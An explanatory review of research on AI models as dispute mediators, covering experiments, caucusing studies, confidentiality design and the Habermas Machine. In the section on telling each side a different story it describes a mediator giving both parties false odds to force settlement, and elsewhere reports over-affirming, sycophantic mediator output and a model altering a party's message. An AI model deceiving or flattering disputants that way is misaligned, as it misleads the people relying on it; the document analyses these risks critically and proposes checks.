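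In early experiments, the model commented on disputes without taking part in them. For *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 finished KODIS conversations and rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how badly each moment needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for disputes that later collapsed and 3.2 for those that settled. Then 106 people each compared one of its messages with one by an untrained human, without knowing which was which, and 71 preferred the model's. In an earlier study by Tan and colleagues, which used 50 invented disputes, evaluators rated GPT-4o's messages at least as good as those of human non-experts in 84% of cases, and often marked the humans down for proposing a very specific solution or saying who was at fault.

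Hale and colleagues also ran 98 live disputes with untrained human mediators, then checked when a model would have stepped in. Among the mediators whose timing was most like the model's, 11% of disputes collapsed, compared with 29% among the rest. Part of this gap may come from easy disputes, in which neither the human nor the model interrupts. But a second comparison, based on the reasons for interrupting and excluding disputes where the human stayed silent, showed a similar pattern.

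*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) then put the AI in the conversation. The study recruited 164 people to play the seller and used GPT-4o as the buyer, partly so that the buyer would be angry often enough to need a mediator. Of the sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had an untrained human mediator and 59 had none. Buyer and seller took strict turns, and the mediator could speak after any message. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and the larger GPT-5 wrote a message if the score was above 7. The human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions. They were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if they could, and to step in for hostility, deadlock, misunderstandings, unreasonable demands or a direct request.

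Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues to show how much each mattered. The AI buyer always put 57 points on the refund. Both kinds of mediator could see how both sides had divided their points, which is a large advantage over a mediator who knows only what Ravi and Dana choose to type in front of each other.

Fewer disputes collapsed with the AI mediator (47%) than with no mediator (54%) or a human one (58%), but differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53).

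The effect on emotion was clearer. Hale and Gratch had GPT-4.1 score the emotions in every message and compared the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. Anger, fear and sadness together fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI mediator spoke. They did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have spoken. Compassion and joy rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI, but here the three groups did not differ significantly. The scores are rough. GPT-4.1's ratings of anger agreed moderately well with people's (a correlation of 0.58), but its ratings of fear were almost unrelated to theirs (0.03).

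The AI mediator also proposed trades far more often, at 38% of its opportunities compared with 7% for the humans. The humans typically told both sides that they would have to compromise. The AI proposed specific packages, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it, with both sides updating their reviews in either case.

To see whether the trades paid off, Hale and Gratch first measured how much room for trading each dispute had. They treated each side's points as a list of four numbers and calculated

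1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x is the buyer's list and y is the seller's. The result is 0 when both sides care about the issues in the same proportions and 1 when they care about entirely different ones. Suppose a seller puts 60 points on getting the bad review removed and only 20 on avoiding a refund. The buyer's 57 points for the refund and the seller's 60 for the review then make an easy exchange.

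The more room there was for trading, the better sellers did with the AI mediator relative to a human one (p = 0.04). Buyers' points followed a similar pattern that was not significant (p = 0.16), and the result for both sides' combined points was borderline (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch counted a collapsed dispute as zero points for each side, so higher scores could reflect better deals, fewer breakdowns, or both. The results suggest that the AI was better than an untrained human at finding trades, but they don't show whether it was better than having no mediator, because the comparison leaves out disputes without one.

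Only one side of each dispute in the experiment was human, so it could not show whether an AI mediator treats two people evenly. The other side was a GPT-4o buyer, which may respond to a GPT-5 mediator's suggestions more readily than Ravi or Dana would. The mediator could also see an honest points table, which Ravi and Dana are unlikely to fill in.

### When a party will not give way

Chen and colleagues studied how mediation changes when disputants behave more or less aggressively. They took 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court and had language models play the parties and the mediator in more than 14,000 simulations. In some simulations, they gave one party or every party one of five conflict styles from a standard questionnaire. For example, a competing party puts its own interests first and tries to dominate, while an accommodating party puts the other side's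 interests first. A mediation succeeded if every party accepted the final solution.

| Style | Success, one party has it | Success, all parties have it | Satisfaction (0–100), all parties have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82% | 82% | 55 |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 61 |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% | 59 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 53 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 45 |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 35 |

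A single competing party cut the success rate from 82% to 29%. Accommodating parties nearly always reached agreement but were less satisfied than compromising ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as outward agreement that hides unmet needs. If Dana is accommodating, she may accept £7,400 for the bill alone and regret it, and the mediator's log will still list the case as a success.

The disputants were AI models, and models told to compete may be more stubborn than people, who also have to earn a living. Legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with versions reconstructed by other experts and mostly rated the two about equal. They preferred the human version most often on the mediator's awareness of fairness (25% of cases, against 10% for the simulation). Chen and colleagues measured agreement, satisfaction and the risk of a lawsuit, but not which party got which terms. Their results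 suggest that aggression makes talks fail, but don't show whether it gets the aggressive party a better deal when talks succeed.

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, set a harder test. They built 40 scenarios from real conflicts and kept only those that simulated parties failed to resolve in all three attempts without a mediator. The mediator saw the public background and the conversation but none of the parties' private preferences, which makes this closer to Ravi and Dana's chat than the jersey experiment was. Yun and colleagues scored agreement from 0 to 1 and measured the mediator's contribution as

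(agreement with a mediator − agreement without one) / (1 − agreement without one)

so a mediator that raised agreement from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4 mini, closed 34% of it on average. The other seven ranged from 16% to 33%. They included no top-tier model from the large developers, so these figures probably understate what is now possible.

When the parties were competing, every mediator's contribution dropped by 19 to 64 points. It also dropped when they were accommodating, perhaps because such parties get closer to agreement on their own, leaving the mediator less to add. Intervening more often didn't help, and two of the models that responded fastest when agreement slipped were among the least effective overall. In competitive disputes, interventions worked best early in the conversation, before the parties' positions hardened, which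 supports asking about needs before anyone names a price.

Better instructions can help somewhat. *ProMediate* (2025), an earlier simulated test of negotiations among several parties, compared a generic mediator with one designed around social skills. In its hard setting, agreement rose by 10.7% with the social mediator and 7.0% with the generic one.

### Forceful wording and the first word

The most serious worry about a shared chat is that the more forceful party will shape the mediator's assessment of the dispute. Yang and colleagues only conjectured this, but other researchers have measured related effects in models that judge arguments or debate each other.

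*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested models that had to choose the better of two answers. Under an ordinary judging prompt, rewriting one answer in a more confident tone shifted its chance of being chosen by 4 to 11 percentage points. Under a second method, SCoT, the shift was 8 to 14 points. The paper attributes this increase to criteria such as fluency and authority, which an assertive tone helps to satisfy. A third method, PBP, cut the shift to between 0 and 2 points. The effect is therefore modest, and the operator's choice of judging method can increase it or nearly remove it.

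Skilful argument has a larger effect. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had four models of different ability write arguments for each side of 15 appeal cases on which human judges had disagreed, then asked 20 model set-ups to decide the cases. Each advocate argued for either side at random, so each would have won about half the time before a judge that decided only on the merits. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

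Suttle and Lillis also gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, but this made little difference for most of the judges. The summary should have narrowed the gap if the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, so the result suggests that presentation mattered as well as content.

Mediating is different from judging, and unlike a litigant facing a ruling, Dana can refuse a proposal. But a mediator that drafts terms also has to decide whose account to start from. If Ravi has another chatbot polish his messages while Dana types hers on the bus, he may gain some of the advantage the stronger advocates had.

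Speaking first can also be an advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied debates in which one strong model and two weak ones answered in sequence and the majority decided. The strong model's influence on the final answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three models debated abortion, climate change and gun violence as a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant. In the early rounds, all three leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but by the closing remarks the order no longer mattered much. A first speaker's advantage may therefore weaken over several rounds of discussion, but there is no time for that if the mediator drafts terms straight after the opening statements.

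In a payment dispute, the person claiming the money, here Ravi, naturally speaks first. Holding back his opening statement until Dana has written hers keeps her from just reacting to it, but the model still reads one statement before the other. The application can randomize the order, or have the model draft the proposal a second time with the order reversed and compare the drafts. It can check for the effects of names and tone in the same way.

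An AI mediator can invite quieter members to speak, a safeguard that researchers have tested with groups of real people. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups had to pool facts to reach a decision. The AI facilitator addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, and it increased the number of facts contributed by the member who shared the least. Its messages averaged 79 words, while those of human facilitators averaged 9.

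A facilitator that talks a lot can leave people less room to speak. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied groups of three who had five minutes to divide money among charities. Participants said the AI made the discussion more inclusive, yet they took fewer turns when it was present, and it may not have changed what the groups decided. Dana could feel heard without getting a better price, so an operator should check the terms people reach as well as their satisfaction scores.

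Another option is to restrict what the facilitator knows. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI summarises the discussion and prompts quiet members but cannot see the facts that determine the best choice. The AI can influence the process but has no basis for favouring an answer. A mediator for Ravi and Dana could work this way during the opening statements and the questions about needs. It would see their price demands only when it was time to propose terms.

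A shared chat protects Dana well against false statements, because she can read them and reply, but less well against framing. If the mediator sums up the dispute as "how much of the £10,000 should Dana pay?", it says nothing false, but it makes Ravi's bill the starting point and any reduction a favour to her. She may not notice, particularly if the summary is polite and gives her side equal space. The mediator could instead start from something neither party chose as an opening position, for example the contract price of each item and a list of the items Ravi has finished, and ask both of them to correct that list before it mentions a total.

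## Holding separate private sessions with each party

A caucus lets Dana tell the mediator what early tiling is worth to her without Ravi reading it. The mediator can then account for this in a proposal without quoting her.

A single model that remembers both private sessions has to protect confidential facts by filtering what it repeats. With a separate instance for each party, the application passes on a message only after the party sending it has read and approved the text.

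### Where a secret can escape

Both builds take the parties through intake, consent to disclose, messages between the sessions, a proposal and the replies to it.

At intake, each party describes the dispute and answers the AI's questions about dates, documents and limits. If a single model interviews Ravi first, its questions to Dana can reveal what he said. For example, if it asks whether she agreed to pay extra for waterproofing, she can infer that Ravi raised the subject. The designer can prevent this by keeping the two intakes separate until both are finished. Separate instances don't have this problem unless they share information in another way, such as through a case folder where Ravi has uploaded a supplier's final demand. However, they are more vulnerable to false accounts. If Ravi says he has finished 90% of the tiling, a single model can compare that with Dana's version and go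 back to ask him how many square metres are left. Ravi's own instance has only his account, and it may help him make the claim more persuasive.

The AI then asks Ravi what it may pass on. One yes or no can't cover the whole session, because he may be happy for Dana to know that he is free next week but not that he owes his suppliers money. He may also let the mediator suggest a payment date as long as it doesn't say where the idea came from. A single model has to respect these wishes while the private facts are still in its memory, and Yang and colleagues found that models' privacy scores can fall as a conversation goes on. If Dana has a separate instance, it can't reveal Ravi's debts however she questions it, because it was never told about them. Ravi's own messages could still give something away if he misjudges them. For example, he may approve "I can start on Monday" without noticing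 that it suggests he has no other work.

A single model can also change a message when passing it on. Suppose Ravi says angrily that he won't go below £7,000. The model might tell Dana, more calmly, that he has "some flexibility around £7,000". Ravi never said that, but Dana will bargain as if he had. With separate instances, Ravi approves the exact words and the application delivers them unchanged. Dana's instance can still tell her that the message sounds like a bluff, and Ravi won't see that comment.

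The proposal is where a single model is most useful, because it knows both limits and both sides of the tiling trade. But even a proposal that quotes nobody can reveal a limit. Suppose everyone knows that the mediator proposes the midpoint m between Ravi's limit r and Dana's limit d, so that m = (r + d)/2. Dana knows d and sees m, so she can work out that

r = 2m − d

If the proposal is £6,500 and Dana's limit is £7,500, Ravi's limit must be £5,500. The application can hide his exact limit by picking a price at random from the middle half of the range between the two limits, here £6,000 to £7,000. If that price is £6,500, Dana can conclude only that Ravi's limit is between £3,500 and about £6,170. However, one party may get up to three-quarters of the joint gain by luck. The application should draw the price only once, because repeated draws would let Dana narrow the range.

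Separate instances can't calculate a midpoint or spot the tiling trade on their own. Bergen and Kraus (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, where their own system gets information from only one party. A small program can help by asking both parties to put a figure on each item in the same list. If Dana enters £1,500 as the value of early tiling to her and Ravi enters £400 as its cost to him, the program tells them only that the deal should include it. Dana learns that it costs Ravi less than £1,500, and Ravi learns that it is worth more than £400 to her. Someone still has to think of adding early tiling to the list.

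A party's reply to a proposal can also give the other party information. If Ravi sees that Dana has accepted £6,500 before he answers, he knows she will pay at least that much and may hold out for £7,000. The application can instead collect both answers privately and announce only whether both parties accepted. If they didn't, a party who accepted learns that the other refused, but a party who refused doesn't learn the other's answer. The application should also protect a party's reasons for refusing, which the next proposal can reveal. If Dana privately explains that she can't pay before March and the next proposal moves the payment date to April, Ravi can guess her reason.

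A designer can combine the two builds. Each party's session loads only that party's conversation and the facts the other party has agreed to share. A third instance, which talks to neither party, reads everything and outputs only proposed terms. Dana then can't coax Ravi's secrets out of the model in conversation, but she can still draw conclusions from the terms. Both of them also have to trust a third instance they can't question.

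### What people do when the other side leaves the room

Human mediators have used caucuses, or private sessions with one party, for decades. *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, 1988) draws on 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York, where two observers coded what people said, turn by turn. Most of the parties knew each other, as neighbours, relatives or former partners, for example, and they argued about money, property, behaviour and visits to children. Mediators called at least one caucus in 32 of the 49 hearings with usable recordings, and 27 of those 32 had complete data on the disputants.

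| Share of disputants' turns that contained | Joint session | Caucus |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile question | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Swearing or an angry display | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| A new proposal | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Praise of oneself | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| An attack on the other's character | 1.0% | 2.0% |

People calmed down in private and came up with more ideas, but they also praised themselves and attacked the absent party's character about twice as often. Welton and colleagues thought many of these statements were probably less than truthful, since nobody was there to object. They cite research by Harnett and Wall in which mediators tended to recommend solutions that favoured whoever argued most vigorously.

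The mediators also behaved differently in caucus. In joint sessions, they spoke favourably about each party's position in roughly 0.7% of their turns. In caucus, the figures were 1.4% for the complainant and 0.5% for the respondent, and the mediators favoured the complainant whichever party was in the room. This preference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). Welton and colleagues suggest that the mediators may have sympathised with the person claiming to be the victim, or that complainants may have had better cases.

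### Do caucuses lead to better settlements?

Welton and colleagues could not answer this question, because many disputants refused to fill in questionnaires and were hard to reach months later. Studies that did measure outcomes appear to have conflicting results.

Swaab and Brett (2007) analysed 1,381 labour and family mediations in the Netherlands in *Caucus with Care*. The mediators filled in a questionnaire straight after each case, covering any private meetings and how the mediation ended. Cases in which the mediator met the parties privately before the first joint session were more likely to settle and less likely to end with the parties on worse terms. There was less personal conflict afterwards when mediators used these early meetings to build trust, but more conflict when they pushed the parties to accept a proposal, which did not make a settlement more likely. Private meetings held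 midway through the mediation had a much weaker effect.

*What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016) covers 116 small cases, such as debts and landlord-tenant disputes, that researchers observed as the parties tried to settle on the day of their trial. The parties spent an average of 8% of the session in caucus, although in one case the figure was 71%. People who spent more time in caucus felt more strongly that the mediator had pressured them and controlled the outcome, and they were less satisfied. Caucus time had no significant effect on whether they settled.

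When the researchers checked court records a year later, cases with more caucus time were more likely to have returned to court for enforcement. Their estimate implies that spending an extra ten percentage points of the session in caucus was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of a return, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.8. That interval is wide, and the estimate is fragile because the model fits 21 factors to only 97 cases.

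A companion study covered 135 custody cases between separated parents, according to the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016) reports that parents who spent more time in caucus were more likely to feel that the mediator respected them and did not take sides. But they also became more hopeless about their situation and less confident that they could work with the other parent. Caucus time had no significant effect on whether parents reached agreement, and the researchers found no effects on the outcomes they measured months later.

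Harder cases may explain some of this. Mediators often separate people because talks are going badly, and those people would probably have been less satisfied and more likely to return to court anyway. Welton and colleagues found that talks in New York hearings were already going worse before mediators separated the parties. In the first third of hearings that later included a caucus, 28% of disputants' turns contained arguments for their own side, compared with 14% in hearings without one. New proposals were about a quarter as common in the hearings that later included a caucus.

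The Maryland researchers tried to rule this out by adjusting for whether anyone had ever called the police, what the parties thought of mediation beforehand and how they behaved during it. They concluded that caucusing itself did harm. Their adjustments may miss what prompts a mediator to separate the parties, such as a stalemate after twenty minutes. Caucusing also affects how the parties behave during the session, so adjusting for that behaviour can bias the estimate in either direction.

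Selection may have affected the Dutch results too. The family mediators held fewer early private meetings when personal conflict was high, which would make those meetings look better than they were. The labour mediators held more of them when the parties' goals clashed, which would make the meetings look worse than they were. The Dutch mediators also rated their own cases, whereas the Maryland researchers asked the parties and read the court files.

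The studies also measured different things. Swaab and Brett asked whether mediators met the parties before the joint session and what they were trying to do in those meetings. The Maryland researchers measured the share of the session spent in caucus. Shack (2016), in *Maryland Research Offers Insight into What Works (And What Doesn't)*, points out that they did not examine what happened in the caucuses, so the way mediators ran them may have caused the problems. A mediator with a trial starting that afternoon has a strong reason to use caucuses to push for a settlement figure, and the parties' complaints about pressure fit that explanation.

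The custody results suggest how both accounts could be right. A parent who hears every concession from the mediator may credit the mediator for it and never see the other parent being reasonable. Trust in the mediator then rises while trust between the parents falls. This matters less to a tenant who wants a deposit back and will never see the landlord again. Ravi and Dana are somewhere in between, since he would have to come back to her house to finish the tiles.

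None of these studies assigned caucuses at random, so they are weak evidence of cause and effect. Together, they support a private intake aimed at understanding each party and then talks that both can see, rather than long private sessions about price. Some AI services may keep the parties apart throughout. The evidence from human mediation is of little help in judging that arrangement, because even the most extreme case in the District Court study spent 29% of its time in joint session.

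### An AI that prepares one party

Human mediators often skip the early private meeting that Swaab and Brett found useful. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators cited by Bergen and Kraus, 34% had no substantive discussion with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. An AI could meet privately with every party at the same time and at little cost, so Bergen and Kraus built one and compared it with professional mediators.

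The system used four copies of GPT-4o. One estimated the person's priorities and mood, one held the conversation, one checked each message before it went out, and one wrote a report for a human mediator. Students imagined that they shared a home with two other people and disagreed with them about chores, guests and quiet hours. They talked for eight to ten minutes with either the AI (20 students) or a human mediator (18 students), and rated themselves from 1 to 5 before and after.

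| Average rating | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 | 3.47 | 3.09 | 3.73 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 | 4.07 | 3.18 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 | 3.87 | 2.91 | 3.82 |
| Prepared to stay true to their principles | 3.60 | 4.07 | 4.09 | 4.27 |
| Prepared to handle frustration | 3.13 | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

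Trust and confidence in the outcome rose significantly in both groups and by similar amounts. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly only with the human mediators, and the last two ratings only with the AI. But these differences may be noise, because Bergen and Kraus tested each group's change separately and not whether one group improved more than the other. The AI was also instructed not to mention in its introduction that it was an AI, but to admit it if asked. People may confide less in a service that discloses this at the start.

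The system was better than the human mediators at estimating what the students cared about. Bergen and Kraus measured this by the root-mean-square error,

√( average of (estimated rating − actual rating)² )

which was 0.61 for the AI and 0.95 for the humans. The humans had to judge the student while also keeping up the conversation, whereas the AI had a separate copy that did nothing else.

This accuracy creates a consent problem. Ravi can decide whether Dana may hear what he typed, but the model may have inferred from his answers that he is short of money. He can't withhold permission for a conclusion he doesn't know about. The system should show him its summary of his position, including anything it has inferred, before another person or program reads it. This would also let him correct mistakes. Bergen and Kraus warn that mediators may rely too heavily on AI summaries that misrepresent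 what a party wants.

The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 on average) but less important after talking to a human (down 0.36). Seeing the issues as less important should make it easier to compromise. The checking copy rejected only 2.6% of messages, probably because each friendly remark was harmless on its own.

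Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less, question vague answers and ask students what they would do if their plan failed. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Confidence in negotiating still rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41, but the rise in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was no longer significant. With groups this small, it is hard to tell whether students trusted the AI less because of the tougher questions. The other two housemates were fictional and the students never negotiated, so the experiment measured how ready they felt to negotiate, not what they would agree to.

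### An AI mediator that starts in private

Adri, an AI mediator from the start-up Dyspute.ai, takes disputes through to a settlement. Dyspute.ai designed it for disputes too small to justify a human mediator's fee, such as those over withheld deposits and missing refunds. The start-up's founder, Renee Jackson, described how Adri works in *Meet Adri*, an interview in Mediation Magazine, which is published by the American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of arbitration and mediation.

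Each party first chats privately with Adri, which asks what happened, when, what documents there are and what a solution might look like. Adri proposes a non-binding settlement immediately after these chats. The parties vote on it, and each can give Adri private feedback, make a counter-offer or wait for a revised proposal. Since Adri looks for overlap between what the two parties want, some part of the system must read both private chats, as in the single-model build.

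Jackson puts the proposal first to avoid the usual manoeuvring over who will name a figure. This saves time but leaves little room for the trust-building that Swaab and Brett found useful. Whether it amounts to the pushing they found harmful depends on whether the system responds to a no vote by calmly asking why or by sending the same offer again with a deadline.

Adri also shows each party how the other voted, although human mediators usually keep such votes hidden. Mediation Magazine quotes Jackson as saying that the company was "very transparent about that". That openness is welcome, but whoever says yes first is still at a disadvantage. If Dana votes for £6,500 before Ravi has voted, he learns that she will pay that much.

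The first version of Adri ran without human involvement, and many testers said they would be more comfortable with a person in the process. Dyspute.ai now sells the system to mediators, who can watch a case and step in if it stalls. Jackson also instructs Adri to work only from the case file, which she says prevents it from inventing facts. That instruction should help, but the case file includes what both parties said in private, so it doesn't stop Adri from revealing one party's private statements to the other. The pilot projects were only starting to produce data when Jackson gave the interview, so it is too early to know whether Adri settles disputes well.

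### Telling each side a different story

The main objection to any go-between is that neither party can hear what it tells the other. Suppose a court would award Ravi either the full £10,000 or nothing, with even odds. A mediator who wants a settlement could privately tell each party that they have only a 40% chance of winning. Leaving legal costs aside, Ravi then expects to get £4,000 from a trial, and Dana expects to pay £6,000. Any settlement between those amounts looks better than a trial to both. If Ravi settles for £4,200, he gets £800 less than the £5,000 his case was worth, and neither party will know that the mediator gave them both false estimates.

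An AI mediator can make both parties pessimistic without bad intentions. If its operator judges it by how many disputes it settles and revises its instructions whenever that number drops, the operator may end up with instructions that have this effect.

Some human mediators would defend a milder version of the practice. Welton and colleagues list among the advantages of caucusing that a mediator can press one side for concessions without emboldening the other, and can encourage a weaker party to stand firm without alienating the stronger one. In both cases, the mediator has to tell one party things it would not say in front of the other. If Dana is the weaker party, she might welcome this, but Ravi might reasonably call it taking sides.

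Software can keep a complete record, which human mediators rarely do in a caucus. If the application shows Ravi the exact text that Dana received from him, and tells Dana that he approved it, the mediator can't misquote him to her. But this covers only messages between the parties, not the AI's own estimate of Ravi's chances if it gives one to Dana.

Catching that requires comparing the two sessions. A program can do part of this by extracting every statement about the same fact and checking that they agree. If the AI has told Ravi and Dana that each has a 40% chance of winning, the figures add up to 80% instead of 100%. An independent reviewer can look for contradictions in wording. The operator can hold back the final text until the check is complete, since a check is much less useful to the parties after they have both signed.

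Selective emphasis is harder to catch. The AI might talk to Ravi mainly about how long courts take and to Dana mainly about how much they cost. Everything it says could be true, and a reviewer who read both transcripts might not conclude that it had done anything wrong. The operator can reduce the problem by having the AI give both parties the same written account of what going to court involves, and by publishing a rule on what it may say to only one of them.

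### Separate instances have the same habits

Using separate instances for Ravi and Dana prevents one kind of contradiction, because no single mediator can play them off against each other. Although the instances share no memory of the dispute, they aren't independent judges, because their general tendencies come from the same training and standing instructions.

Suppose the model tends to treat a written invoice as the natural starting point. Ravi's instance will encourage him to insist on £10,000, and Dana's will advise her to ask for a modest reduction. She may find this advice reassuring because it comes from an AI that has never spoken to Ravi, but both instances have made the same mistake in his favour.

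Agreement between the copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Suppose each instance estimates a fair price, and its error has a shared part with standard deviation s and an independent part with standard deviation e. Averaging the two estimates gives an error with standard deviation

√( s² + e²/2 )

If s is £400 and e is £300, one instance has a typical error of £500, and the average of two has one of £453. Averaging more instances could not bring the typical error below £400. Models from different developers would help more, but only to the extent that their errors differ.

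A shared habit can also do harm when it favours neither side. If both instances affirm as readily as Bergen and Kraus's first version did, Ravi and Dana may each become more certain that they are right. In the court example, this flattery might leave each party believing they have a 60% chance of winning. Ravi would then expect £6,000 from a trial and Dana would expect to pay only £4,000, so a dispute that both had reason to settle would seem worth taking to court. Jackson has avoided having Adri rate the strength of a case, partly because language models tend to be so optimistic about every party's case.

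### Who else can read the sessions

The confidentiality of a private session also depends on the people overseeing the system. Adri's human overseers can see the intake chats, the votes and the private feedback. This lets them catch errors, but like a single model that has heard both sides, they could reveal one party's secrets to the other. If Ravi mentions his suppliers in a private session and an overseer who read it later joins a call with Dana, keeping that information from her depends on the overseer's discretion. The operator could show overseers only a case's progress by default and record each time one of them opens a private chat.

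The records that expose a dishonest go-between are also the most sensitive data in the system. An operator needs them to investigate complaints, but keeping them for years increases the risk that a breach will expose them. A reasonable compromise is to keep them for a fixed period after settlement, long enough for either party to raise a complaint. The company that supplies the model may also hold copies under its own rules.

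The parties should agree on all this before intake, in their agreement to mediate. In May, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a tool that drafts such agreements with AI. For an AI caucus, the agreement should name everyone who can read a private session, state when the operator will delete it and explain what happens if the AI leaks something from it. The operator also needs to find out whether the law that protects conversations with a human mediator covers chat logs, because if the talks fail, Dana's lawyer may ask the court for a copy of Ravi's.

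## Collecting each party's position separately and drafting one agreement

A private chat leaves a long record and gives each party many chances to try to influence the mediator. Collecting each party's position separately shortens the record and gives them fewer chances. Ravi and Dana each write one statement of what happened and what they want, without seeing the other's. A system reads both statements and drafts one agreement, which each of them accepts or refuses. They never address each other, and neither can argue with the system while it drafts.

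Human mediators do something similar when talks stall. Bloomberg Government's *A Mediator’s Private Whisper Can Break a Million-Dollar Deadlock* (2025) describes the "mediator's proposal", a single suggested settlement that the mediator presents to each side separately. Each side tells the mediator in confidence whether it would accept. An AI system can also write many drafts and estimate how each party would rate them before anyone sees one.

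### The Habermas Machine

The main experiment with this procedure is about politics. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 UK residents, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round worked as follows:

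1. Each person privately wrote an opinion of between 10 and 200 words.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate group statements from the opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.
5. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 to get several winners. The participants ranked these themselves, and each wrote a private critique of the top one.
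6. The system drafted revised statements in the same way, using the critiques as well. The participants ranked those too, then chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The third step deals with a gap in ordinary training, where the reward function scores a reply without asking whom it is better for. Here the function also takes in what the person wrote, so it gives each member of the group a separate score. The researchers fitted it to pairs of statements that people had ranked, which amounts to maximising the average of

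log σ( r(oᵢ, y⁺) − r(oᵢ, y⁻) )

where oᵢ is person i's opinion and y⁺ is a statement that person i ranked above y⁻.

The voting rule in the fourth step, the Schulze method, compares the candidates two at a time and counts how many people prefer each. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that link the candidates. Near-copies of a statement can't split the vote. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

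To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This lead was modest, the human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison included no critique round. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

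The critiques helped. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might simply have preferred whichever statement they saw last, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rate revisions from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They ranked the revisions based on the critiques higher.

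Groups also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of the question rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. However, groups seemed to converge just as much in the rounds that the human mediator won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

### How much weight the minority got

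Tessler and colleagues measured this by converting every text into a list of 768 numbers and placing it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best reproduced the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques pulled the text towards the dissenters. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often, with the majority growing in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

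Giving dissenters extra weight is appealing in a discussion of public policy, but in a dispute over money it encourages the parties to object. If Dana knows the second draft will favour whoever objects to the first, she has a reason to object even to a draft she would accept. An operator can limit this by asking the parties only which facts the draft gets wrong.

The team repeated the experiment with 200 people representative of the UK population, in three weekly online sessions. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement rose by a similar amount. There was some evidence that separate groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions, but not on Brexit.

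### Criticisms and successors

Several critics object to aiming for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards it.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses Palomo Hernández's point that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. A commentary in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues partly agree in their follow-up, since people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy.

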